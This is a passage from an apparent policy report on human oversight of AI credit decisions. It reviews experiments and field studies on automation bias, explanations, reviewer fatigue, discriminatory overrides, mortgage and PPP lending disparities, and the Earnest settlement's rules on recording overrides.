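Green and Chen ran two older experiments that included loans. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would default, with a risk score to help them. The workers could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the score's, and they did not rely on the score more when it performed well. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a related 2019 result about criminal defendants, in which people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but significantly worse than the algorithm.

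The other experiment, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), had 2,140 lay participants in two settings, including government loans for home improvement. In the loan setting, seeing a risk score made participants more reluctant to accept risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. The score did not have to be wrong to have this effect. A reviewer who looks at default probabilities all day may start to refuse applicants the lender's policy would accept.

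### Explanations and assistants

Lenders and lawmakers often hope that an explanation will help a reviewer to spot a bad recommendation. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested this with 306 participants and a loan task designed for laypeople. Each participant worked through ten applications:

1. The participant read 11 facts about the applicant, such as income and credit history, and decided whether the person was creditworthy.
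2. The participant then saw the AI's prediction, which was right for seven of the ten applications.
3. Some participants could also explore explanations of that prediction, through a dashboard, a scripted chatbot or an assistant built on the language model GPT-4.
4. The participant kept or changed the original decision.

The most important cases for oversight are those where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong. In these cases, participants who saw only the prediction kept their correct answer 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the GPT-4 assistant.

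Explanations did help some people whose first answer was wrong. Participants who saw only the prediction switched to the AI's correct answer 35% of the time, compared with 60% for those who had the basic scripted chatbot. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Average accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group, below the AI's 70%.

Participants who discussed each file with the GPT-4 assistant spent 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 22 minutes for those who saw only the prediction. Despite the extra time, they were the worst at identifying the factors that mattered most to the credit model and the least likely to stand by a correct answer. The much stronger language models available now would probably describe the credit model more accurately, but they might also defend a wrong recommendation more convincingly.

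Other designs have done better. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested ways of choosing which language-model analysis to show alongside an AI's recommendation. Under one method, participants agreed with wrong recommendations less often than people who never saw the recommendations and matched them only by coincidence. The analysis must have given participants some reason to doubt the AI, whereas He and colleagues' explanations described how the AI had reached its answer.

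*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is also encouraging. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim, often over a debt. Reviewers used an AI assistant to check whether cases met a list of requirements. They caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations but accepted some, and reviewers and assistant together were generally more accurate than either alone. Checking whether a document meets a stated requirement is probably easier than predicting whether a stranger will repay. A lender might expect more from a reviewer who compares payslips with a form than from one who tries to improve on a score.

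An explanation also helps only if the reviewer wants to see it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played lenders who could see an AI's predictions of default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised some groups. In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when combining them with their private information would have made their decisions more accurate.

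### When applicants do the checking

The largest of these credit experiments tested consumers rather than reviewers. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for the UK's FCA, recruited 8,860 British adults. Each participant imagined being the applicant in five credit card applications, read the lender's message, and decided whether to accept or challenge the result. Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals, each with a different cause:

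- The algorithm used incorrect data, such as a debt collection account that the applicant did not have.
- It relied on a single factor. It refused an applicant with an income of £180,000 who was using only 11% of her credit limit, because of debt collection accounts.
- It left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

Belton and colleagues randomly gave participants one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but did not show which data the algorithm had used. The other three did show this, and the fullest also gave the algorithm's exact rule. The table gives the percentage of participants who judged correctly.

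| Explanation | All five cases | Incorrect data | One factor | Facts left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All available data | 82 | 92 | 77 | 51 |
| Factors used | 79 | 94 | 71 | 40 |
| Factors used, with averages and sources | 78 | 95 | 71 | 36 |
| The same, plus the exact rule | 75 | 93 | 59 | 31 |

Almost all participants noticed incorrect data, whichever explanation they received. But the more they knew about the algorithm's logic, the less often they challenged faulty logic. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it rather than whether the rule made sense, but they did not design the experiment to test this hypothesis. Participants with fuller explanations also felt more confident about challenging wrong decisions, although they were worse at it.

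These results bear most directly on rights to contest a decision, such as those in the EU's new consumer credit rules. They suggest that applicants can use an explanation to find an outdated phone bill but will often accept a bad rule. They do not show how many errors a lender's reviewers would catch, because reviewers know the lender's policy, see hundreds of files and have no loan of their own at stake. The messages, which *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces, also told participants that the lender would reconsider only if they gave "a valid, appropriate reason", a condition reviewers do not face. Reviewers may well make the same mistake of checking whether a rule was followed without asking whether it makes sense, but this would need to be tested.

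### Why attention slips

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the basic difficulty of supervising automated systems in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it well. The person usually has little to do and loses practice, but has to take over when something unusual happens. A loan officer who has approved the model's suggestions for three years is in a similar position when the credit bureau's data feed breaks.

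Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, shows how a better AI could lead to worse decisions. In the paper's mathematical model, a person checks a case only if the chance that the AI is wrong is greater than the effort of checking, measured as a share of what a correct decision is worth to her. Suppose that share is 10%, and the AI has a 12% chance of error in each of 1,000 cases. She checks them all and, because the model assumes that checking always works, corrects all 120 errors. If the AI's chance of error then falls to 8%, she stops checking, and 80 errors get through.

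Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the candidates' mathematical ability. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and others had a perfect AI or none. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. They were also less accurate, but the difference was statistically significant only on a measure that accounted for the recruiters' confidence.

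The experiment is better evidence about effort than about accuracy. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. Recruiters with the stronger AI did about ten points worse than if they had simply copied it, and Collins concludes that they relied on it too little. He also points out that the two groups read differently worded descriptions of their AI, which may have affected how hard they worked. The study gives lenders reason to expect less effort from reviewers as a credit model improves, but it does not justify buying a worse model.

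Attention is harder to sustain when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a loan file is a different task, but the same may well happen to reviewers. In the credit experiments above, the machine was wrong in between 18% and 60% of cases. A reviewer who reads 20 files a day from a model with a 2% error rate will see about two errors a week, and she may never learn which files they were in. She will probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants in those experiments did.

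Another common worry is anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgement towards it. A reviewer who sees a score of 612 before she opens the file may read everything in it as confirmation. The recent evidence for this among professionals is weak. Dreyfuss and Hoong varied whether specialists saw the application or the AI's signal first and found no systematic effect, although the signal came first in only a tenth of cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions in which arbitrary changes in an algorithm's predictions hardly affected experts' decisions. These experts had a full application to read, so the results don't show that a clerk who sees only a score would be equally unaffected.

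Time pressure and tiredness show up in data from an actual lender. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan approved in 2024 with the profit they calculated it would have made on the AI's terms.

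Officers' changes added slightly less profit during the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner. The drop was larger in complex cases, such as when the borrower had loans elsewhere or the officer did not know the borrower's industry. Together, complexity and tiredness accounted for about 38% of what the statistical model could explain, far more than any useful information officers brought to the decision did.

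### What successful reviewers knew

The same Chinese officers did best when they used soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to reduce to numbers. Their written comments mentioned, for instance, a borrower's suppliers, help the borrower could expect from family, or the story behind a lawsuit. Officers who recorded such details tended to improve on the AI's terms, even though the AI had more than 20,000 variables. Officers added less value when they had a personal connection to the borrower or to the colleague who had brought in the application.

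The gains and losses from officers' changes roughly cancelled out. The changes raised profit in 52% of cases, but the mean effect was a loss of about 0.5% of the amount lent. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved, so these officers were not just rubber-stamping its recommendations. The company had brought people back in 2023 because its fully automated system was refusing too many applicants. However, the study covers only approved loans, so it can't show whether officers were right to refuse people the AI would have accepted.

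In July 2024 the company began judging officers explicitly on how many of their loans defaulted, as well as on how many they approved. Soft information then became more valuable and personal ties did less harm, but complexity and tiredness did more harm, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) ran the best-known experiment supporting human discretion. They worked with a company that supplies credit scores to firms making monthly credit decisions. Half of these lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them adjust the machine's score, while the other half relied mainly on the score. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the extra discretion led to a greater reduction in credit risk, especially for private clients without social media accounts.

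In these cases, there was little public information and the lender may have known the client. The firms were giving trade credit, which lets a business customer take goods now and pay later. A supplier might hear from its own drivers that a customer's warehouse is half empty, but a bank employee reviewing a stranger's online application usually has no such source. Chen and colleagues also doubt that the result carries over to ordinary loans, which last longer and charge explicit interest.

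*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines how staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The staff saw a risk score for each report, but a technical fault had caused the system to miscalculate some of the scores. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a manager's approval to override it.

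Staff could do this because they knew what the caller had alleged, which was not part of the score, and could read the family's records themselves. A low score would look odd to someone who had read a family's long history of serious reports. The study does not show that every override was right, or that staff would have noticed a fault that made all scores slightly too high.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) found in *The Power of Disagreement* that people could recognise a similar mismatch in a lending algorithm's reasoning. In their field experiment, evaluators and an algorithm judged loan applications together. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and only some saw the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone.

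In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that evaluators improved on an already very accurate algorithm by making a small number of corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators did best when they disagreed because the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict the reasons given for it, such as a recommendation to refuse an applicant that listed ten years in the same job and no missed payments as the main factors. Seeing the rationale did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them choose the right cases. They wrongly refused fewer good applicants without significantly increasing risky approvals.

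A rationale helped Wang and colleagues' evaluators, whereas explanations led He and colleagues' participants to abandon correct answers. The reason for this difference is unclear, but an explanation may be useful mainly to people who can check it against other information. Wang and colleagues' evaluators assessed loan applications in the field, and some had rich information to compare with the rationale. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang report from a field experiment at an Asian microloan company that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and machine explanations.

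Some evidence from medicine supports this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI lacked did.

Complexity alone does not justify referring a case to a person. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic underwriting of car loans in a randomised experiment. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans. According to Chen and colleagues' account of the study, they fell behind partly because they were worse at processing numerical information in complex cases. This casts doubt on the practice of automating simple cases and referring complicated ones to people. The algorithm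 may be better suited to a complicated file with complete data, but a suspicious phone bill needs a person who can ask about it, even if the file is simple.

### From the laboratory to a lender

Professional experience does not by itself solve these problems. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, more experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker AI but worse with the stronger and perfect ones, because they were more willing to depart from the AI's recommendations. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's study, less experienced specialists did worse on their own but gained more from the AI. Experienced staff may override more in any setting, and whether that helps depends on how good the model is and what information the staff have that the model lacks.

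*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank, where giving a human banker the final say over AI investment advice did not reduce the quality of the advice. Customers were also more likely to follow the advice when a banker had been involved. This gives banks a commercial reason to keep people in the loop, but it also means customers are more likely to act on any mistake the banker misses.

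In one important respect, laboratory tasks probably understate what a good reviewer can do. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists could not call an applicant, ask for a receipt or correct a record, so none of them could have discovered that Dana had paid her phone bill. The experiments therefore apply more to lenders that give reviewers the same data as the model and ask for a second opinion than to lenders whose reviewers gather new facts.

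In other respects, errors are easier to catch in an experiment than in a lender's office. Experimenters often tell participants how accurate the AI is, or warn them that it makes mistakes, and pay them for correct answers. A lender's reviewer may not know any of the model's error rates and may have a queue to clear. She may also worry about being blamed for an override, which is hardly a concern for participants in an hour-long online task.

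Few studies have randomly given working loan officers a modern AI assistant and followed the loans they made. The registered trial *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* is meant to do part of this. Its researchers plan to train general AI models on a bank's past lending data, offer the resulting assistant to randomly chosen loan officers, and measure how well they screen credit applications with it.

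## Can human review make lending less fair or harder to explain?

A reviewer who catches 40% of a model's errors may catch most of the errors affecting one group of applicants and few of those affecting another. A lender that measures only her overall accuracy won't notice. Testing the model for fairness won't reveal the difference either, because it arises after the model has produced its scores.

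Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the invented lender, and the model scores 60% of each group above the cut-off. In each group, 40 of the people just below the cut-off have an old bill recorded as unpaid that they have paid. The reviewer can approve them if they send a receipt, but she has to ask for it. She tends to phone people whose employer she recognises, and she recognises more of the employers of people in group A. She also refuses some applicants above the cut-off because something in their file worries her.

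| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants above the cut-off | 600 | 600 |
| Low-side overrides | +30 | +10 |
| High-side overrides | −5 | −15 |
| Approved in the end | 625 | 595 |
| Approval rate | 62.5% | 59.5% |

The model approves groups A and B at the same rate, but human overrides create a gap of three percentage points in the lender's final approvals. Low-side overrides account for two points and high-side overrides for one. All 40 low-side overrides were correct, so a lender that counted only errors would find no problem with them. But applicants with a wrong record had a 75% chance of getting it corrected in group A and a 25% chance in group B.

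The totals look the same whether the reviewer chooses whom to phone by ethnicity or really does choose by employer. The first is disparate treatment, and the second is a neutral habit with a disparate impact.

### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, tested what professionals do with biased and unbiased recommendations. The experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, involved 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The lending half went as follows:

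1. The researchers recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each received a small sum, which tripled in value, and decided how much to send back to the lender.
2. The researchers trained two models to predict who would send back the most. The "generic" model used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.
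3. Banking professionals stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. They then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third had no AI, a third had the generic one and a third had the fair one.
4. Each professional earned whatever one of the chosen applicants had sent back.

The hiring half was similar, except that applicants did sums and the professionals earned more if the people they hired got more sums right.

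The researchers warned professionals given the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning seems to have made little difference, since these professionals followed the generic AI about as often as others followed the fair AI. Neither group followed its AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking its advice.

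Without AI, the professionals favoured women over otherwise similar men. This preference disappeared among those with the fair AI. Those with the generic AI, which strongly favoured men, came to favour men too. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

The professionals' own preferences mattered too. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones. People who said they preferred a certain kind of applicant were more likely to choose that kind, to about the same extent with either AI or with none. The researchers had feared that the fair AI would help people act on their preferences more effectively. It didn't, but it didn't stop them from acting on those preferences.

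EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre's policy unit, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but support for the second depends on what human oversight is compared with. Professionals with the generic AI treated women worse than professionals without AI did, but probably better than the generic AI would have on its own, because they often ignored it.

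A real lender could also hide some of what the professionals saw. The experiment showed each applicant's gender and nationality, and the generic AI put a grade next to each. A reviewer who reads payslips will usually see a name, but the lender need not draw attention to it on her screen.

Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The full report on the project, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving them that guidance, a way to justify their overrides, and data on their own biases.

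### Why a blind score can leave a biased belief intact

Lenders commonly try to make a model fair by excluding protected characteristics from it. If the model makes the decision, two applicants who differ only in their group get the same result. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows mathematically that excluding these characteristics may not make decisions fair if the model only advises a person who makes the decision.

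Their argument concerns a decision-maker who wants to be accurate but overestimates the difference between two groups. A prediction that ignores group membership tells her how applicants with a certain kind of file perform on average. She can use it to correct her view of that average, but it gives her no evidence about the difference, so she keeps her mistaken belief. If she sees a separate prediction for each group, she can correct that belief as well. In the paper's simplest case, with two groups of equal size, the expected result is:

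gap in her estimates = w × gap she believed in + (1 − w) × actual gap

Here w is the weight she gives her old belief. It is 1 with a blind prediction. With separate predictions, it falls as the model's training data grow, unless she is so certain that no evidence can change her mind.

Suppose applicants with a certain kind of file repay 96% of the time if they belong to group A and 95% if they belong to group B. Dana's lender approves anyone with at least a 94% chance of repaying. One of its loan officers is right about the average repayment rate overall but believes the gap between the groups is eight points instead of one.

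| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual chance of repayment | 96% | 95% | 1 |
| Blind prediction | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0 |
| Officer's estimate after the blind prediction | 99.5% | 91.5% | 8 |
| Officer's estimate after separate predictions, if w is ¼ | 96.9% | 94.1% | 2.75 |

The blind model would approve both applicants if it decided alone. The officer who sees its prediction refuses the applicant from group B, but she would have approved both if she had seen separate predictions.

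This result concerns leaving group membership out of a model and does not cover other ways of making a model fairer, such as adjusting it until approval rates are equal. Lenders cannot easily solve the problem by adding group membership to the model, because a score that depends on an applicant's race or sex is likely to be unlawful. A lender could instead keep the reviewer from learning the applicant's group, so that she cannot apply her belief about it, or limit what she may take into account.

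Gillis and colleagues also ran an online experiment, whose results they call preliminary. The 1,241 participants guessed how well people had done on a maths test. They saw each person's age, gender and education, and the average score of similar people. Women had done better than men. When the average score combined men and women, participants guessed on average that women had done worse. When they saw separate averages for men and women, the gap between their guesses for the two groups was close to zero.

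Participants went wrong mainly because they misjudged how education and performance were related for each gender, not out of simple prejudice. When they saw the combined average, they rated men and women of the same age and education about equally. Showing them separate averages widened the difference in guesses for men and women with matching profiles, this time in women's favour. The experiment therefore supports the general warning that a blind prediction can lead to unequal human decisions, but it doesn't cleanly test what happens when the person is openly biased.

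### Mortgage decisions after an automated recommendation

American mortgages provide evidence from real lending. A lender typically enters an application into an automated underwriting system run by a government-backed institution such as Fannie Mae. The system recommends whether to approve the application, and it cannot use race or neighbourhood. An underwriter, rather than the loan officer who dealt with the applicant, then makes the final decision and may depart from the recommendation.

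*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) analysed nearly nine million such mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. The table shows the number of additional refusals per 100 applicants, compared with White applicants.

| Applicants compared | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
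|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 3.1 |
| Those with the same automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Those who also had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans, at the same lender | 2 | 1 |

If lenders had simply followed the automated recommendations, different applicants would have got loans, but the gap in overall refusal rates between Black and White applicants would still have been about nine points. The drop from 9 to 4.3 therefore does not show that people were responsible for about half of the gap.

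Among otherwise similar applicants, underwriters were more likely to refuse a Black applicant whom the system had recommended, and more likely to approve a White applicant whom it had not. This looks like the pattern in the invented example. However, many departures from the system's recommendations follow from "overlays", stricter standards that a lender adds to the system's own. If a bank's managers decide to refuse everyone with a credit score below 640, an underwriter who applies this rule is not exercising discretion. The managers made that choice as overseers, and they would have to change it.

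The remaining two points could reflect bias or something that underwriters knew and the researchers didn't, such as an applicant's savings. To investigate, Bhutta and colleagues examined the recommendations of the automated system, which considers savings but cannot consider race. It was still 1.5 points less likely to recommend Black applicants than White applicants who looked the same in the researchers' data. That difference must come from information the researchers lacked, and underwriters with stricter standards may have refused some applicants because of the same information.

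They also compared the 100 largest lenders. Lenders that were stricter with White applicants had larger unexplained gaps, while the least strict had gaps close to zero. This fits with strict lenders applying tough standards to everyone and minority applicants more often falling short on something not in the data. Bhutta and colleagues (2025) maintain in the published version that such factors explain at least part of the remaining gaps. This explanation has less support for Hispanic and Asian applicants, because the automated system showed almost no unexplained difference between them and White applicants.

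These results suggest that unequal treatment by underwriters accounts for at most a small part of the gap in refusals. A study using data from the early 1990s had found an unexplained gap of about eight percentage points. But unequal treatment can begin before the underwriter sees the file. Lenders often gave unverified information or an incomplete application as the reason for the unexplained refusals. Bhutta and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have given minority applicants less help with their documents. They cite research in which minority applicants were more likely to complete an application when they had a minority loan officer. A lender may therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse someone, such as a missing payslip, only because staff didn't ask for the document.

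An earlier study put more of the blame on loan officers. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders did not. Bhutta and colleagues object that this line of research did not account for credit scores when measuring rejections. Minority borrowers still paid more when an algorithm made the decision, as the summary's title indicates.

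### Loans without credit risk

The Paycheck Protection Program, a US programme for small firms during the pandemic, avoided much of this uncertainty. Private lenders made the loans, and the government guaranteed them in full. A formula based on payroll set the amount, and all borrowers got the same terms. Lenders therefore had no reason to worry that a particular firm would not repay, so hidden credit risk could not justify a racial gap.

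Lenders had to choose whom to serve because they received far more applications than they could handle. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied how those choices changed at smaller banks that switched to outside software for processing applications partway through the programme. Black-owned firms had received 4.4% of these banks' loans. Automation raised that share by six percentage points compared with similar banks that did not automate, or by 4.3 points after accounting for loan and firm characteristics.

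Some of the increase was unrelated to prejudice. Automation made small loans cheaper to process and let banks serve areas where they had no branches, and both changes helped Black-owned firms. To see whether lenders also treated similar applications differently, Howell and colleagues used about 280,000 applications to an online marketplace that sent them almost at random, with no control by applicants, to banks and to fintechs, which are highly automated online lenders. Black-owned firms were 3.9 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar firms to get a loan from a bank, but there was no gap at fintechs.

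Automation also increased lending to Black-owned firms more in places where anti-Black attitudes were stronger, according to measures such as racist internet searches. Neither firms' cash flow nor fraud explained the differences between lenders. These findings are good evidence that bank staff discriminated, but they can't show that the individual employees who handled the applications were prejudiced.

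The software in this study checked payrolls and moved files through processing but didn't predict defaults, so the results do not show that a credit-scoring model would be fairer than a loan officer. They do show that staff can discriminate by choosing which file to open next, without judging creditworthiness. A lender with a referral band must also decide the order in which referred files are reviewed. If reviewers can pick their cases, one group of applicants may wait three days for an answer and another three weeks, even if both groups eventually have the same approval rate.

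Jansen and colleagues dealt with hidden information differently, by studying a car lender that randomly assigned about two million applications to either a machine or human underwriters. The two groups of applicants should therefore have been alike even in respects that nobody recorded. They found that the machine earned higher profits. The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate for loans to high-risk borrowers of more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved more loans just under that limit than the machine did, to riskier borrowers and at lower interest rates. After three years, the machine's loans in that range had a default rate eight percentage points lower.

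Jansen and colleagues suspect that underwriters wanted to win business from car dealers, who collect competing offers. If so, some underwriters were using their discretion for their own benefit. The researchers reported no results by race or sex, so readers cannot tell which groups got the favourable treatment.

### When the file only says "judgement"

The first section mentioned an applicant with 631 points whom a reviewer refused after learning that his employer had just closed. The model would have approved him, so its output contains no reason for the refusal, only a list of the factors that lowered his score, with a short credit history at the top. If the reviewer records her override as "judgement", the software that writes refusal notices fills in the required reason with the first factor on the list, and the applicant reads that his credit history is too short.

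He may now spend two years building a longer credit history when he needed a new job. He also can't correct a mistake. If the company had closed only one of its two sites and he worked at the other, he wouldn't know to tell the lender. The notice lists a real weakness in his file, but it doesn't meet the legal duty to give the actual reasons for the decision.

If a reviewer approves an applicant with 612 points and gives only "judgement" as the reason, that applicant is unlikely to complain. But if another applicant with 612 points is declined and asks why, the lender can't explain why it treated the two differently. It also can't check whether the reviewer asked both of them for the same documents.

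A useful record might read, "Employer closed on 3 May, confirmed by phone. No other income." The lender can put that in the notice, the applicant can dispute it, and another reviewer can apply the same standard. A reviewer could still write down a respectable reason that was not her real one, but she has to find a fact that supports it, and the lender can check whether she overlooked the same fact in other files.

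### Earnest's overrides and what they taught its models

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest, a student lender, had several of these problems. The allegations are in their July 2025 settlement, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denied them, and no court ruled on whether they were true.

Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to its model's recommendations. In practice, the office alleged, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and no practice of recording them. It gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider but did not tell them how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm even if the score called for a higher rate. Some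 applicants with similar finances got different results.

Staff also contributed to the alleged faults in the refusal notices. Employees who refused an application had to choose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. If the real reason was missing, they chose another one. At various times the menu left out educational factors that Earnest's models used, such as the ranking of an applicant's school. Later, Earnest used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached that decision.

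Asking people to supply missing explanations therefore does not guarantee true ones. A menu of reasons lets the lender count how often staff use each one, but it needs an "other" option with space to write, and someone has to add new reasons when staff choose "other" often.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office also alleged that human choices carried over into Earnest's models. The office said that Earnest had trained its refinancing model on discretionary human selections of variables, without firm procedures for deciding whether the variables would predict repayment. It also said that Earnest had then designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. The office's press release described this as training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions".

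Suppose the invented lender trains its next model to predict which applicants near the cut-off its reviewers will approve. Last year the reviewers approved 30 of the 40 people in group A who had paid an old bill, but only 10 of the 40 in group B. The new model has no data on anyone's group, but it does have postcodes, and it learns that people from certain postcodes tend to get approved. The reviewer's habit of phoning people with familiar employers now affects every applicant's score. If the lender then tests the model by how often its predictions match the decisions of experienced staff, the model will appear to perform very well.

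Training the model on repayment instead of approval avoids copying the reviewers' decisions directly. But the lender still sees repayment only from the people reviewers approved. In this example, it learns whether 30 people from group A repaid but only 10 from group B, so the next model will have less evidence about group B.

Even a correct override can leave an error in the next model's training data. If the reviewer approves Dana but leaves her phone bill wrongly marked as unpaid, the data will later show that someone with an unpaid bill repaid her loan. With enough such cases, the model may learn that unpaid bills are harmless and approve people who really don't pay them. The reviewer should therefore correct the record as well as the decision, and the lender should keep both the original and corrected records.

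Under the settlement, Earnest agreed to control overrides so that they do not violate fair lending law. It must document every judgemental decision and keep the record for at least four years. For each application, it must keep the model's prediction and a record of how it used that prediction. It must also have a way to check that every reason on a refusal notice is accurate.

The office alleged that Earnest had broken federal credit law by scoring applicants on the average default rate at their college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often. This disparate impact claim might be treated differently today because the federal regulation no longer recognises such claims. The allegations about overrides relied on Massachusetts consumer protection law, and those about notices relied on the duty to give reasons, which still applies.

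### What discretion can put right

A lender could avoid all of these problems by forbidding overrides, but then Dana would suffer for the credit bureau's mistake. Such mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) examines whether inaccuracies in credit scores contribute to disparities for minority and low-income applicants. If they do, a reviewer who corrects records would help those groups most.

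Strict scoring can also be harder on poorer applicants. *The Influence of Bureau Scores, Customized Scores and Judgmental Review*, an older study of one bank's loans, found that strictly applying the bank's own scoring model led to more refusals of low- and moderate-income borrowers than a simple judgemental system did. This contradicts the assumption that human decisions are always less generous than automated ones, though more approvals are not necessarily better for these borrowers, since some may default.

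*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of hiring, found that recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than an AI's, and that people and AI together produced the fairest lists. This shows that adding a person doesn't always add bias, but lenders can't count on the same result because recruiters choose among candidates and don't predict repayment.

The argument for discretion is strongest when the reviewer can establish a fact. In the example at the start of this section, the lender could require the reviewer to ask all 80 people with an old bill for a receipt, which would take some extra phone calls. If they all sent one, she would approve 40 from each group instead of 30 and 10. The low-side overrides would no longer create a gap, and she would correct twice as many errors.

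The German applicant was living on severance pay until his pension began, a situation no checklist would have covered. A reviewer had to understand his circumstances and decide that the usual rule made no sense. But if the lender accepts ten months of severance pay as income for him, it should also accept it for the next applicant in the same position, and it can only do that if the reviewer recorded why she approved his loan.

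## Who is held responsible when a person and a model disagree?

A written reason for an override helps the lender treat the next applicant the same way. It also ties a particular employee to the loan. If the borrower stops paying, anyone who opens the file can see that the model recommended refusal and who approved the loan anyway.

The model scored Dana at 612 because of an unpaid phone bill, and the reviewer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse her credit. The reviewer can follow or overrule the recommendation, which may be right or wrong.

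| | The bill is unpaid, so refusing is right | Dana paid the bill, so refusing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer follows the model | Nobody has a reason to ask about the decision | Dana loses the loan. If she complains, the reviewer can point to the score |
| Reviewer overrules the model | The lender takes a risk it did not want, and the file names the reviewer | Dana gets the loan. She will probably repay it, and nobody will notice. If she defaults, the file names the reviewer |

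If Dana paid the bill, overruling the model is better for both Dana and the lender. But the reviewer takes a personal risk only when she overrules the model. Even a correct override can end badly, because the reviewer can check Dana's receipt but can't know whether Dana will lose her job next spring.

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), written for the French supervisor ACPR, argues that staff who use an algorithm should remain independent of it, because experts can spot its obvious errors. But an operator who validates decisions may become liable for them, especially when she contradicts the algorithm. Staff may therefore follow its results systematically, even when they are wrong. Prenio and Yong took up this warning.

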